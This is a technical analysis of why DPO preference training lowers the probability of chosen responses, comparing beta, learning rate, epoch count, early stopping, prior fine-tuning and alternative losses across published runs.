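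In the DPO run that *ACPO* reports for a vision-language model, the probability of preferred responses fell markedly only after step 1,000. But Razin and colleagues found falls within runs of just 100 steps on a single prompt.

### Drops at the start of a new epoch

The three-epoch logs show the fall happening in stages. In the table, the entries on either side of each epoch boundary are 100 steps apart:

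| Point in training | Zephyr-7B-beta, chosen | User's three-epoch run, chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Start | -254.2 | -296.5 |
| Last entry of epoch 1 | -259.6 | -298.9 |
| First entry of epoch 2 | -265.6 | -303.0 |
| Last entry of epoch 2 | -272.9 | -315.8 |
| First entry of epoch 3 | -277.6 | -324.8 |
| End | -299.5 | -339.7 |

Single log entries are noisy, especially for Zephyr-7B-beta. All its logged accuracies are multiples of 1/64, so each figure probably averages only 64 pairs. During the first epoch, its chosen log-probability once fell by 6 between two entries and recovered half of that by the next. Averages over several entries are more reliable. The mean chosen log-probability over the first five entries of epoch 2 is 6 lower than over the last five entries of epoch 1, and the same comparison between epochs 2 and 3 gives a drop of 13.

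The learning rate can't have caused these drops, because it was declining smoothly at both boundaries. The training loss, however, fell abruptly. In the Zephyr-7B-beta log it went from 0.50 to 0.09 at the first boundary and from 0.13 to 0.02 at the second, because the model was repeating pairs it had already trained on and had memorised many of them. It never trained on the held-out pairs, so the drop on those must be a side effect of further training on memorised pairs.

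In both runs, most of the fall came after the first epoch, so the logs would have shown only a small fall if training had ended there. Zephyr-7B-beta's chosen responses lost 5 in the first epoch, 13 in the second and 27 in the third, and those in the user's run lost 2, 17 and 24.

### Does the fall level off?

In the three-epoch runs, the probability of chosen responses kept falling after the loss was close to zero. Zephyr-7B-beta's training loss was mostly between 0.005 and 0.02 in the third epoch, yet its held-out chosen responses lost more probability than in the first two epochs combined. Pairs with a large margin get little weight, which makes the gradients small, but the optimiser may partly explain why the fall continued. Both runs used Adam, which divides each update by the size of recent gradients, so smaller gradients don't necessarily lead to equally small steps.

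In all four logs, the chosen log-probability flattens or at least changes more slowly towards the end. Zephyr-7B-beta's moved by only about 1 over the last 300 steps, and the QLoRA run's was almost constant over the last fifth of its epoch. But the schedules reduce the learning rate to nearly zero by then. The QLoRA run's flat curve mostly reflects its schedule, because the loss was far from saturated. At the start of the flat stretch, the learning rate was about 8% of its peak. The training loss was still above 0.5, and the average held-out margin was only 0.66, which corresponds to a gradient weight of 0.34, compared with 0.5 at the start of training.

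GPT-2 Medium gives better evidence of the fall slowing with saturation, though not of it stopping. Its chosen log-probability fell by 33 between epochs 1 and 100 and by another 28 between epochs 100 and 1,000. The fall per epoch slowed, but the curve would still get steeper on a logarithmic time axis. A continuing fall is consistent with the loss, which has no minimum at any finite margin. If the model can separate all the training pairs, every further step still widens the margins a little. Sasaki and Sato's analysis implies that the update keeps growing while its direction becomes fixed. If that direction lowers the probability of the chosen responses, their log-probability keeps falling, ever more slowly, with no lower limit. The analysis assumes that the model's outputs change linearly with its weights, which Sasaki and Sato acknowledge may not hold throughout the training of a large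 model.

In the four Zephyr runs where it fell, the chosen log-probability stayed below its starting value after step 500, although it sometimes rose by up to 6 between two entries.

### Does stopping early avoid it?

Developers often stop training when the loss on held-out pairs stops improving. The table compares the end of each run with an earlier point. For the three-epoch runs, that point is the entry with the lowest held-out loss.

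| Run | Stopping point | Held-out loss | Margin | Accuracy | Change in chosen log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | Step 400 | 0.496 | 1.51 | 80% | -0.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | End | 0.750 | 3.80 | 78% | -45.2 |
| User's three-epoch run | Step 800 | 0.477 | 1.55 | 79% | -3.7 |
| User's three-epoch run | End | 0.687 | 3.76 | 79% | -43.2 |
| One-epoch run | Step 100 | 0.585 | 0.47 | 70% | -41.0 |
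| One-epoch run | End | 0.504 | 1.00 | 75% | -105.0 |
| One-epoch QLoRA run | Step 100 | 0.679 | 0.03 | 70% | +4.5 |
| One-epoch QLoRA run | Step 300 | 0.593 | 0.41 | 72% | -44.4 |
| One-epoch QLoRA run | End | 0.547 | 0.66 | 74% | -86.1 |

Stopping the three-epoch runs at their lowest held-out loss would have avoided more than 90% of the fall. The model would have picked out the preferred response about as often, since accuracy on held-out pairs was no higher at the end. The later epochs widened the average margin, but they also produced large margins in favor of the rejected response on some pairs, which raised the loss. Zephyr-7B-beta's held-out loss ended above its starting value of 0.693. On the held-out pairs alone, the finished run would not meet the formal definition of likelihood displacement, which requires the loss to fall.

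The same rule would not have helped in the one-epoch runs, because their held-out loss was still falling or flat when training ended. At the lower beta, stopping earlier reduces both the fall and the margin, by roughly similar proportions. After 100 steps the one-epoch run had reached 39% of its final fall and 47% of its final margin. After 300 steps the QLoRA run had reached 52% of its final fall and 61% of its final margin. The only entry in the QLoRA log with no fall is the first, when the model had barely begun to separate the responses.

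Hugging Face published the final version of Zephyr-7B-beta, after the full fall of 45. At its release, it ranked highest among chat models of its size on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two tests in which a language model grades the answers. The model card has no scores for the checkpoint at step 400, when there had been almost no fall, so it's unclear whether that checkpoint would have done as well.

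## How do beta and the learning rate change the fall?

Beta and the learning rate largely determine how far DPO widens the log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses. In the public Zephyr logs, a wider gap usually comes with a larger fall in the probability of the chosen responses. With a higher beta, DPO reaches the same margin with less widening, so it can separate the two responses before most of the fall occurs. Several sweeps of beta support parts of this account, but few track the probability of the chosen responses, and none isolates the effect of the learning rate.

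### The two effects of beta

Write $\Delta$ for the amount by which training has widened a pair's log-probability gap. The margin is then $\beta\Delta$, and the loss changes with the gap at the rate

$$
\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).
$$

The beta in front of the logistic function scales the gradient of every pair. At the start of training $\Delta$ is zero, so the gradient has size $\beta/2$. The beta inside the logistic function determines how soon a pair stops contributing much. The pair's weight, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 when $\beta\Delta$ reaches $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$.

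| Beta | Gradient at the start | Widening at weight 0.25 | Widening at weight 0.05 | Widening at weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 11 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 110 | 294 | 460 |

No pair ever drops out completely, so 0.05 is only a convenient cut-off.

Because of the second effect, changing beta doesn't rescale all gradients equally. A small increase in beta enlarges the gradient for pairs with a margin below about 1.28 and shrinks it for pairs with a larger margin. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in SimPO, a related loss without a reference model. In SimPO, a larger beta filters out pairs that the model already separates well and puts more weight on pairs it ranks incorrectly.

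The calculation limits only how far the gap widens. The same widening can come with a large fall or none, so whether a small beta leads to a larger fall depends on how the gap and the fall are related in real runs.

### Similar gaps, similar falls

The Zephyr logs allow a rough comparison, since dividing a logged margin by beta gives the widening of the gap. These four entries have similar widenings:

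| Run and point in training | Beta | Margin | Widening of the gap | Chosen fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta, end | 0.1 | 3.80 | 38 | 45 |
| User's three-epoch run, end | 0.1 | 3.76 | 38 | 43 |
| One-epoch QLoRA run, step 300 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 41 | 44 |
| One-epoch run, step 100 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 47 | 41 |

Beta differs tenfold between the first two rows and the last two, and the margin differs by roughly the same factor. But the chosen responses lost between 41 and 45 in every case. In these runs, beta seems to have affected the fall mainly through the width of the gap.

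Two runs with about the same loss can have very different falls. Zephyr-7B-beta reached a held-out loss of about 0.50 at step 400 with almost no fall, while the one-epoch run ended at about the same loss after a fall of 105. The first run used a beta of 0.1, so widening the gap by 15 was enough to reach that loss. The second used a beta of 0.01 and widened the gap by 100.

The runs also differ in length, batch size and, in one case, training method, so this isn't a controlled test. They all come from one family of models, so the relationship between gap and fall may differ in other families.

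A small beta permits a large fall but does not guarantee one. With beta at 0.01, the gap has to widen by 294 to bring a pair's weight down to 0.05. The logs show that it had widened by about a third of that when the one-epoch run ended, so the number of steps and the learning rate had limited the run more than saturation had. Lowering beta further, to 0.001, would probably have made much less difference than lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01, because the run was not close to the limit that beta sets.

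### Plain gradient descent and Adam

Beta's first effect, scaling the gradient, depends on the optimizer. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each update is the learning rate times the gradient, so cutting beta tenfold makes the first step ten times smaller. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, checked this by measuring the first gradients of SGD runs at four betas between 0.0005 and 0.01. The gradients agreed to within about 2% after each was divided by its beta.

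Adam, the optimizer in most DPO runs, removes most of this effect when it divides by the size of recent gradients. If a parameter's gradient is $\beta h$, where $h$ is everything other than the leading beta, the update is

$$
-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon/\beta}.
$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are running averages of $h$ and $h^2$, and $\epsilon$ is a constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. The leading beta cancels everywhere except in the term $\epsilon/\beta$, which matters only when beta is extremely small.

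Kruzhilov estimated the beta at which this term halves the update. At the start of training, it was about $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback and $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ for Mamba-2 2.7B, which has a different architecture, on HH-RLHF. Both values fell sharply during training as the gradients grew. Even the higher starting value is about 900 times smaller than a beta of 0.01.

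Runs with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, fit this estimate. Qwen3 4B trained on UltraFeedback for six epochs at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ stayed close to the reference model when beta was $10^{-6}$ or less, but clearly learned at a beta of 0.001.

With Adam, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 hardly changes the size of the early steps, but each pair keeps contributing to the gradient until the gap between its preferred and rejected responses is ten times wider. With SGD, the same change also shrinks the steps, which counteracts the effect of pairs contributing for longer.

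### A threshold model for SGD

Kruzhilov combines the two effects in a simple model. Training on a pair effectively stops once its gradient, $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, drops below a tolerance $\tau$. This tolerance stands for everything that ends progress in practice: noise between batches, a declining learning rate and a limited number of steps. Solving for the gap gives

$$
\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau.
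$$

The model predicts no real progress if beta is at most $2\tau$, because the gradient is below the tolerance from the start. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, the final gap grows with beta until beta reaches about $4.6\tau$, then shrinks as saturation becomes the main limit.

To test the shape of this curve, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3 4B with SGD on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from NVIDIA with about 36,000 training pairs after filtering. The runs used LoRA, a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, a batch size of 24 and six epochs. Kruzhilov tested 14 betas from 0.0005 to 0.3, most with two to five random seeds.

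Drift from the reference model did not simply decline as beta rose. At betas of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01, the final KL divergence per token was 0.04, 0.35, 0.83 and 0.54. The full sweep places the peak between 0.0025 and 0.003. The table gives a selection of its results on held-out pairs, with the margin calculated as beta times the mean widening:

| Beta | KL per token | Mean widening of the gap | Median widening | 95th percentile | Mean margin |
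|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.042 | 16 | 10 | 112 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.353 | 28 | 18 | 177 | 0.03 |
| 0.002 | 0.833 | 122 | 70 | 607 | 0.24 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 87 | 708 | 0.38 |
| 0.003 | 0.994 | 152 | 88 | 707 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.540 | 75 | 49 | 321 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.130 | 29 | 24 | 106 | 1.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.019 | 15 | 14 | 40 | 2.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.010 | 12 | 12 | 32 | 3.69 |

The peak implies a tolerance of about 0.0006, which puts the dead zone below 0.0012. The curve has the predicted shape, but Kruzhilov fitted the tolerance to this same sweep and acknowledges that the agreement checks only internal consistency.

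The model also fits the measurements loosely. Its limit for a single pair is 3.6 times the measured mean at a beta of 0.01, but only 1.7 times the mean at 0.3. The gap also still widens in the dead zone, by 16 at the lowest beta.

This sweep is only indirect evidence about the chosen responses, because Kruzhilov reports gradients, accuracy, the gap and KL, but not the chosen log-probability. The KL is averaged over responses that the trained model writes itself, and these can drift a long way without indicating what happened to the chosen ones. If the gap and the fall were related as in the Zephyr logs, the chosen log-probability would have fallen by well over 100 at the peak, but nobody has checked this for HelpSteer3 or for SGD.

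Practitioners are unlikely to see the left side of the curve, because it comes from gradient scaling, which Adam mostly removes, and occurs at betas well below the usual range. Between 0.01 and 0.3, drift falls steadily as beta rises, which is the direction the saturation effect predicts for Adam.

### The learning rate

In the threshold model, the tolerance is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate halves the tolerance, which halves the beta at the peak and doubles the largest gap that training can reach. The effect is smaller at higher betas. Starting from a tolerance of 0.0006, doubling the learning rate raises the limit on the gap by 73% at a beta of 0.0025, by 26% at 0.01 and by 14% at 0.1. The sweep used a single learning rate, so it did not test these predictions.

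Kruzhilov also compared pairs of SGD runs in which the learning rate times beta was the same. Matching this product cancels the gradient scaling, so the first steps are equally large and any later difference comes mainly from saturation. The table gives the results after six epochs:

| Data and model | Beta | Learning rate | Held-out loss | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3 4B | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 0.521 | 0.814 |
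| UltraFeedback, Qwen3 4B | 0.02 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.522 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral 3B | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.662 | 0.721 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral 3B | 0.03 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.659 | 0.116 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3 4B | 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.583 | 0.085 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3 4B | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.585 | 0.008 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.005 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 0.661 | 4.056 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.015 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 0.659 | 1.325 |

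Within each pair, the final losses are nearly identical, but the run with the lower beta drifted between 3 and 10 times as far. The tenfold ratio is the least certain, because a KL of 0.008 is close to the noise in the estimate. The losses can match because they depend only on the beta-scaled margin, not on how far the gap itself has widened.

The first two rows show no difference in loss, but on AlpacaEval 2 the run with the higher beta and smaller drift had a length-corrected win rate of 62%, against 49% for the other.

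These pairs change beta and the learning rate together, so they don't isolate the effect of the learning rate. The earlier reports don't either, because their runs at different learning rates also used different models and data. Under Adam, the learning rate largely sets the size of each step, so a lower one should delay the fall, much as stopping earlier would. It would also slow the growth of the margin.

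### Sweeps that track the chosen responses

Two studies from 2024 varied beta and measured the probability of chosen responses on held-out pairs. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues trained Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They tried six betas for DPO, using Adam, a batch size of 32 and a peak learning rate of either $5 \times 10^{-6}$ or $1 \times 10^{-5}$. They trained for at most one epoch, on UltraFeedback or on a private collection of more than 100,000 pairs, and recorded the average log-probability per token of the chosen responses every 50 steps.

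That average declined during DPO training. In the 7-billion-parameter runs on UltraFeedback, the setting with the lowest chosen log-probability typically also had the widest gap. This agrees with the Zephyr logs, though these runs use a different model family and share most of their settings with one another. The saturation calculation would predict that this setting had the smallest beta.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested seven betas on open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model for one epoch on the TL;DR summaries and saved four intermediate checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they plotted the win rate of the model's summaries, as judged by GPT-4, against the square root of the average fall in the log-probability of chosen responses.

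Rafailov and colleagues plot the square root of the fall. Negative numbers have no real square root, so the plot could not show a run in which the chosen responses gained probability. They mention no such runs. This suggests that the fall occurred in up to 21 DPO configurations (three model sizes and seven betas), although the models and data were closely related.

They also found a clear link between beta and the KL divergence at the end of training, and they treat a smaller beta as allowing more drift. At the same betas, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the two larger models, so a beta that keeps a large model close to its reference may not do so for a small one.

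### Avoiding the fall or barely training

A setting can keep the chosen responses near their starting probability just because the model has hardly changed. The loss and the margin are poor measures of how much the model has changed, since both depend on beta. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, the mean margin was 0.01 at a beta of 0.0005 and 2.98 at a beta of 0.2, but the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities widened by similar amounts, 16 and 15.

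The widening varied more across pairs in the run with the smaller beta. The median was 14 at a beta of 0.2 and 10 at 0.0005, while the 95th percentile was 40 at 0.2 and 112 at 0.0005. With the smaller beta, nearly every pair keeps its full weight, so pairs that are easy to separate keep moving. With the larger beta, those pairs saturate and the gradient comes mostly from the rest. The larger beta therefore separated the typical pair further with less than half the KL.

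The best-documented cases of real learning without much of a fall are the two three-epoch Zephyr runs, with beta at 0.1, at their lowest held-out loss. Their margins had grown to about 1.5, so their gaps had widened by 15 and 16, because the rejected responses had become less probable. The one-epoch QLoRA run, with beta at 0.01, had no fall at step 100, but its gap had widened by only 3.

No sweep has yet shown numerically that a high beta keeps the log-probability of chosen responses near its starting value through a whole run. The HelpSteer3 runs at betas of 0.2 and 0.3 are the most promising candidates. Their gaps widened by 12 to 15 over six epochs, about as much as in those two early checkpoints, and their KL stayed below 0.02 per token. Measuring the chosen log-probability in these runs would show whether it fell.

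But the smallest fall may not give the best model. In the Pythia sweep, win rates first improved as the chosen responses lost probability, and declined only after the fall passed a certain size. Shi and colleagues likewise found that the best Command R models were often in the middle of the range, both for the probability of chosen responses and for the gap between chosen and rejected ones. At least in those two setups, a beta high enough to prevent any fall might also have kept the model from improving as much as it could.

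## Does fine-tuning on the chosen responses first cause the fall?

Developers often fine-tune a model on the chosen responses before running DPO on the same pairs. The fall can happen without this step, which was an early explanation for it, because the chosen responses also lose probability in several runs that skip it. But fine-tuning first leaves the model less room to make those responses more likely, and in a comparison on maths problems the fall was larger after it.

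### The argument from KL divergence

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue in *From r to Q* that we should expect DPO to lower the probability of the chosen responses. They start from the limit described earlier for on-policy data, multiplied by beta. Averaged over samples from the reference model, the implicit reward equals minus beta times the KL divergence between the reference model and the model being trained. This average is therefore zero at the start of training and must be negative once the model has changed.

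Rafailov and colleagues point out that this doesn't yet show that the chosen responses lose probability, because the average covers everything the reference model might write. They therefore add a second step, for reference models fine-tuned on the chosen responses. If that fine-tuning worked perfectly, the reference model's samples would have the same distribution as the chosen responses. The average reward of the chosen responses would then also equal minus beta times the KL divergence, so it would have to fall.

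The argument supports an inevitable fall in the likelihood of the chosen response only for a reference model whose samples match the chosen responses, but some later papers leave out this condition. *MaPPO* (2025) describes the argument as showing that DPO "inevitably lowers" that likelihood, and *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) repeats the description almost word for word.

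### The average and the chosen response

A small example shows why the condition matters. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, describe a reference model that can give only three responses, with probabilities of 0.3 for the chosen one, 0.2 for the rejected one and 0.5 for a third. The table adds two hypothetical trained models:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Third response | Change in chosen log-probability | Average change over the reference model's samples |
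|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | -0.41 | -0.49 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.58 | +0.29 | -0.30 |

Both trained models make the chosen response 20 times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same margin and the same DPO loss. The average change is negative for both, as it must be. But the chosen response becomes less likely in model A and more likely in model B, where the probability of the rejected response falls steeply enough to make the average negative.

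The limit also doesn't involve the DPO loss, so it can't explain why DPO would produce model A rather than model B.

### How fine-tuning limits a rise

Real fine-tuning is never perfect, but a more general equation covers that case. Let $p^+$ be the distribution that the chosen responses come from. For any reference model,

$$
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^+}\left[\ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\left(p^+ \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right) - \mathrm{KL}\left(p^+ \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta\right).
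$$

The last divergence can't be negative, so the average log-probability of the chosen responses can rise by at most the first divergence. Fine-tuning lowers this limit by exactly as much as it raises the average log-probability of new chosen responses. Perfect fine-tuning would lower the limit to zero, which is the case that Rafailov and colleagues consider. Without this fine-tuning, the average log-probability can usually rise further, but the equation doesn't imply that it will.

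Like the earlier limit, the ceiling applies to new responses, such as those in held-out pairs, and not to training pairs that a model can memorise. If a training prompt has only one chosen response, that response's log-probability could in principle rise to zero. Sasaki and Sato's long run started without fine-tuning on the chosen responses. After the first epoch, the log-probability of those responses could have risen by 247 but fell by 61 instead, so a lack of room can't explain the fall.

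Gradients give a version of the argument that does apply to training pairs. When DPO begins, every pair has the same weight, so the earlier estimate for a single pair extends to the whole dataset. A small gradient step changes the average chosen log-probability by roughly

$$
\frac{\eta\beta}{2}\left(\lVert \bar g^+ \rVert^2 - \bar g^+ \cdot \bar g^-\right),
$$

where $\bar g^+$ and $\bar g^-$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, averaged over all pairs. Fine-tuning on the same chosen responses moves the model in the direction of $\bar g^+$ until that gradient shrinks towards zero. If it reaches a peak in the average chosen log-probability, no small change to the weights can raise that average any further.

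Fine-tuning usually stops before that. But the first term in the brackets depends on the square of the length of $\bar g^+$, so it shrinks faster than the second as $\bar g^+$ shrinks. If the two average gradients point in broadly similar directions, pushing the rejected responses down then lowers the probability of the chosen ones more than the direct upward push raises it. So fine-tuning first can lead to a fall even when the probability of the chosen responses still has plenty of room to rise.

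### Pythia with and without fine-tuning

Rafailov and colleagues ran DPO on Pythia 2.8B with and without fine-tuning it first, using the TL;DR summaries and the default settings of the original public DPO code. When they fine-tuned first, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected summaries fell while the margin between them grew. When they skipped fine-tuning, the average reward showed little trend and the chosen reward stayed above zero.

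They report a similar contrast for Contrastive Preference Learning, a related method. On a bin-picking task, the implicit rewards rose when training started without fine-tuning.

The Pythia result is what we would expect from the ceiling. An untuned model that didn't write the summaries has a lot of room to make them more likely, and fine-tuning reduces that room. But the result comes from a single model and dataset, and an untuned model with the same amount of room could still have shown a fall.

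The two runs also measure reward against different reference models, so the curves can't show which final model gives the chosen summaries a higher probability. Suppose the average chosen log-probability is -120 in the untuned model. If fine-tuning raises it to -90 and DPO then lowers it to -110, the chosen reward is negative. If DPO alone raises it from -120 to -115, the chosen reward is positive, but the chosen summaries are less likely than after fine-tuning and DPO.

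### Llama-2 on maths problems

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, varied both the starting model and the loss. They had Llama-2-70B-chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. Each pair had a chosen solution with the correct final answer and a rejected one with a wrong answer. They added the human-written solution to the correct ones so that every problem had at least one. With ten pairs per problem, this gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs after filtering.

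Pang and colleagues started from two models, Llama-2-70B-chat and the same model fine-tuned on the chosen solutions. They trained each with plain DPO and with DPO plus an NLL term, which was averaged over the response's tokens and had a weight of 1. Beta was 0.1, the learning rate was 7 × 10⁻⁷ and the batch size was 16. Training lasted at most 5,000 steps, or about 1.4 passes through the pairs.

| Starting model | Loss | Chosen log-probability | Test accuracy |
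|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | DPO | Falls | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned on chosen solutions | DPO | Falls further | 60.3% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | DPO with NLL term | Rises | 73.1% |
| Fine-tuned on chosen solutions | DPO with NLL term | Rises | 73.1% |

The log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected solutions widened in all four runs. Under plain DPO, the chosen solutions lost probability whether or not the model had first been fine-tuned on them, so fine-tuning wasn't necessary for a fall.

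Unlike the untuned model in the Pythia comparison, the chat model had written nearly all the solutions itself, so it had little room to raise their probability even before fine-tuning. If the chosen solutions were random samples from the model's correct answers to a question, their average log-probability could rise by at most $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the model's chance of answering that question correctly. The chat model's accuracy on the test set was 56%, which gives a limit of about 0.6. This figure is approximate because Pang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely tokens, and used some human-written solutions.

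If the ceiling was already that low, something else probably made the fall larger after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions also raised the log-probability of the rejected ones to nearly the same level, which implies that the average gradients of the two groups point in similar directions. Pushing the rejected solutions down during DPO would therefore pull the chosen ones down too. Fine-tuning had also removed much of the upward push on the chosen solutions, and together these effects make the change in the formula negative.

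The NLL runs show that starting from a fine-tuned model does not determine whether the probability of the chosen solutions rises or falls. That probability rose even after fine-tuning, so it still had room to increase. Some of the gain may be memorisation, because when a problem had fewer than ten correct solutions, some of them served as the chosen response in more than one pair.

The fall also depended on the task. Pang and colleagues used a similar procedure with Llama-2-70B-chat on multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and competition math problems (MATH). Training ran for at most 4,000 steps on ARC and 5,000 on MATH, with about 20,000 ARC pairs and 75,000 MATH pairs in the first round. Under plain DPO, the log-probability of the chosen solutions barely increased on either task. So a model's own solutions don't always lose probability, although the KL argument implies they can gain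 little.

### Runs from 2025 and 2026

Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller code models, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B and 1.5B. They trained on 2,500 examples from two tasks. In one, the chosen program was more likely to be correct, and in the other it was more efficient. Every 100 updates, they measured the average log-probability of the responses in 500 of the training examples.

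Fine-tuning alone steadily raised the log-probability of the chosen programs. DPO alone lowered the log-probability of both the chosen and the rejected programs, and the rejected programs' fell further. When DPO followed fine-tuning, the log-probability of the chosen programs fell again. The pattern was the same for both tasks.

These runs are harder to reconcile with the KL argument than the GSM8K runs are. The programs came from human programmers and from code models with 32 to 34 billion parameters, so the small models had not written them and should have been able to raise their probability substantially. The chosen programs instead became less likely, even though the models had not first been fine-tuned on them. The Pythia result therefore doesn't extend to every model that starts without fine-tuning on responses it didn't write.

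On TL;DR, Yuan and colleagues also started DPO without first fine-tuning on the summaries. The probability of the chosen summaries fell for Llama-3 8B but apparently rose for Mistral 7B. In Razin and colleagues' runs with one-token responses, the probability of the chosen token fell with and without prior fine-tuning, and it fell more with fine-tuning in four of six settings.

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) varied the amount of fine-tuning before DPO. They trained GPT-2 small to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, starting DPO either from the pretrained model or after three or nine epochs of fine-tuning. The best accuracy was 89.5% for DPO alone and 90.1% for DPO after nine epochs of fine-tuning.

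We can learn little about the fall from this design, because a classification layer chose between only two labels. Their probabilities add up to one, so widening the gap between them on a pair always makes the correct label more likely. The chosen and rejected responses can both lose probability only if there is a third response to gain it.

### Explanations that do not depend on fine-tuning

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the fall to the updates that lower the probability of the rejected response, which have the largest effect in directions where the loss curves most sharply. DPO makes these updates whatever model it starts from, so this explanation is consistent with the falls in runs without prior fine-tuning.

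*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the effect is stronger when the rejected response is already unlikely. Lowering the probability of an unlikely response shifts probability towards responses that were already likely and makes most others less likely, including the chosen one. This could be why the small code models showed a fall without fine-tuning, since they probably gave low probabilities to programs they hadn't written.

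Pang and colleagues saw a larger fall after fine-tuning on GSM8K. This mechanism alone would have made the fall smaller, because fine-tuning had made the rejected solutions more likely. The shrinking upward push on the chosen solutions fits the result better, but nobody has measured the two effects separately.

### Necessary, sufficient or only aggravating?

The GSM8K and code runs rule out fine-tuning on the chosen responses as a necessary cause. Whether it is sufficient depends on the loss. With plain DPO, the chosen responses lost probability after fine-tuning in all three direct comparisons on full-length responses:

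| Comparison | Without fine-tuning on the chosen responses | After fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, Pythia 2.8B, summaries | Chosen reward stays above zero | Falls |
| Pang and colleagues, Llama-2-70B-chat, maths | Falls | Falls further |
| Yin and colleagues, small code models, programs | Falls | Falls |

The pattern is consistent across the three papers, but they are too few to show that it always holds, especially because the probability of the chosen responses may still be able to rise considerably after a brief round of fine-tuning. When the loss includes an NLL term, fine-tuning on the chosen responses first clearly isn't sufficient to cause the fall.

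The evidence that fine-tuning makes the fall worse is weaker. It comes mainly from the GSM8K runs, where both starting models were trained on the same pairs with the same settings, and from most of the one-token settings. In the Pythia runs, fine-tuning coincided with a change in the direction the probability moved. A stronger test would vary the number of fine-tuning epochs on one dataset and then run the same DPO training from each checkpoint. Logging the chosen log-probability on both training and held-out pairs would show how much of the fall comes from the model forgetting responses it had memorised and how much also affects new responses.

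## Which changes to the loss stop the fall?

In most direct comparisons with DPO, the chosen response stops losing probability when the loss pushes it up harder than it pushes the rejected response down. Losses that only measure the margin between the two responses differently usually don't help. But the extra push can also make the rejected response more likely or slow the growth of the margin.

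### Nine losses on the same summaries

Yuan and colleagues tested one setting of each loss in the nine-loss comparison on Mistral 7B and TL;DR mentioned earlier. The table shows the direction they reported for the change in the chosen summaries' probability on held-out pairs. They did not report the size of these changes.

| Loss | Difference from DPO | Chosen log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | Down (disputed) |
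| R-DPO | Adjusts the margin for the difference in length between the responses | Down |
| SimPO | Drops the reference model, averages log-probabilities over tokens and sets a target margin | Per-token average down |
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever wider one | Per-token average down |
| CPO | Drops the reference model and adds an NLL term | Up |
| RRHF | Penalises only pairs that the model ranks wrongly, and adds an NLL term | Up |
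| SLiC-HF | Penalises only pairs with a gap below a set size, and adds an NLL term | Up |
| DPOP | Adds a penalty when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model | Up |
| SPPO | Gives each response its own target instead of comparing the two | Up |

Under SPPO, the rejected summaries lost probability while the chosen ones gained it. For CPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPOP, Yuan and colleagues describe only the chosen summaries. But they write that the chosen and rejected log-probabilities rose and fell together under every loss, so the rejected summaries may well have gained probability too.

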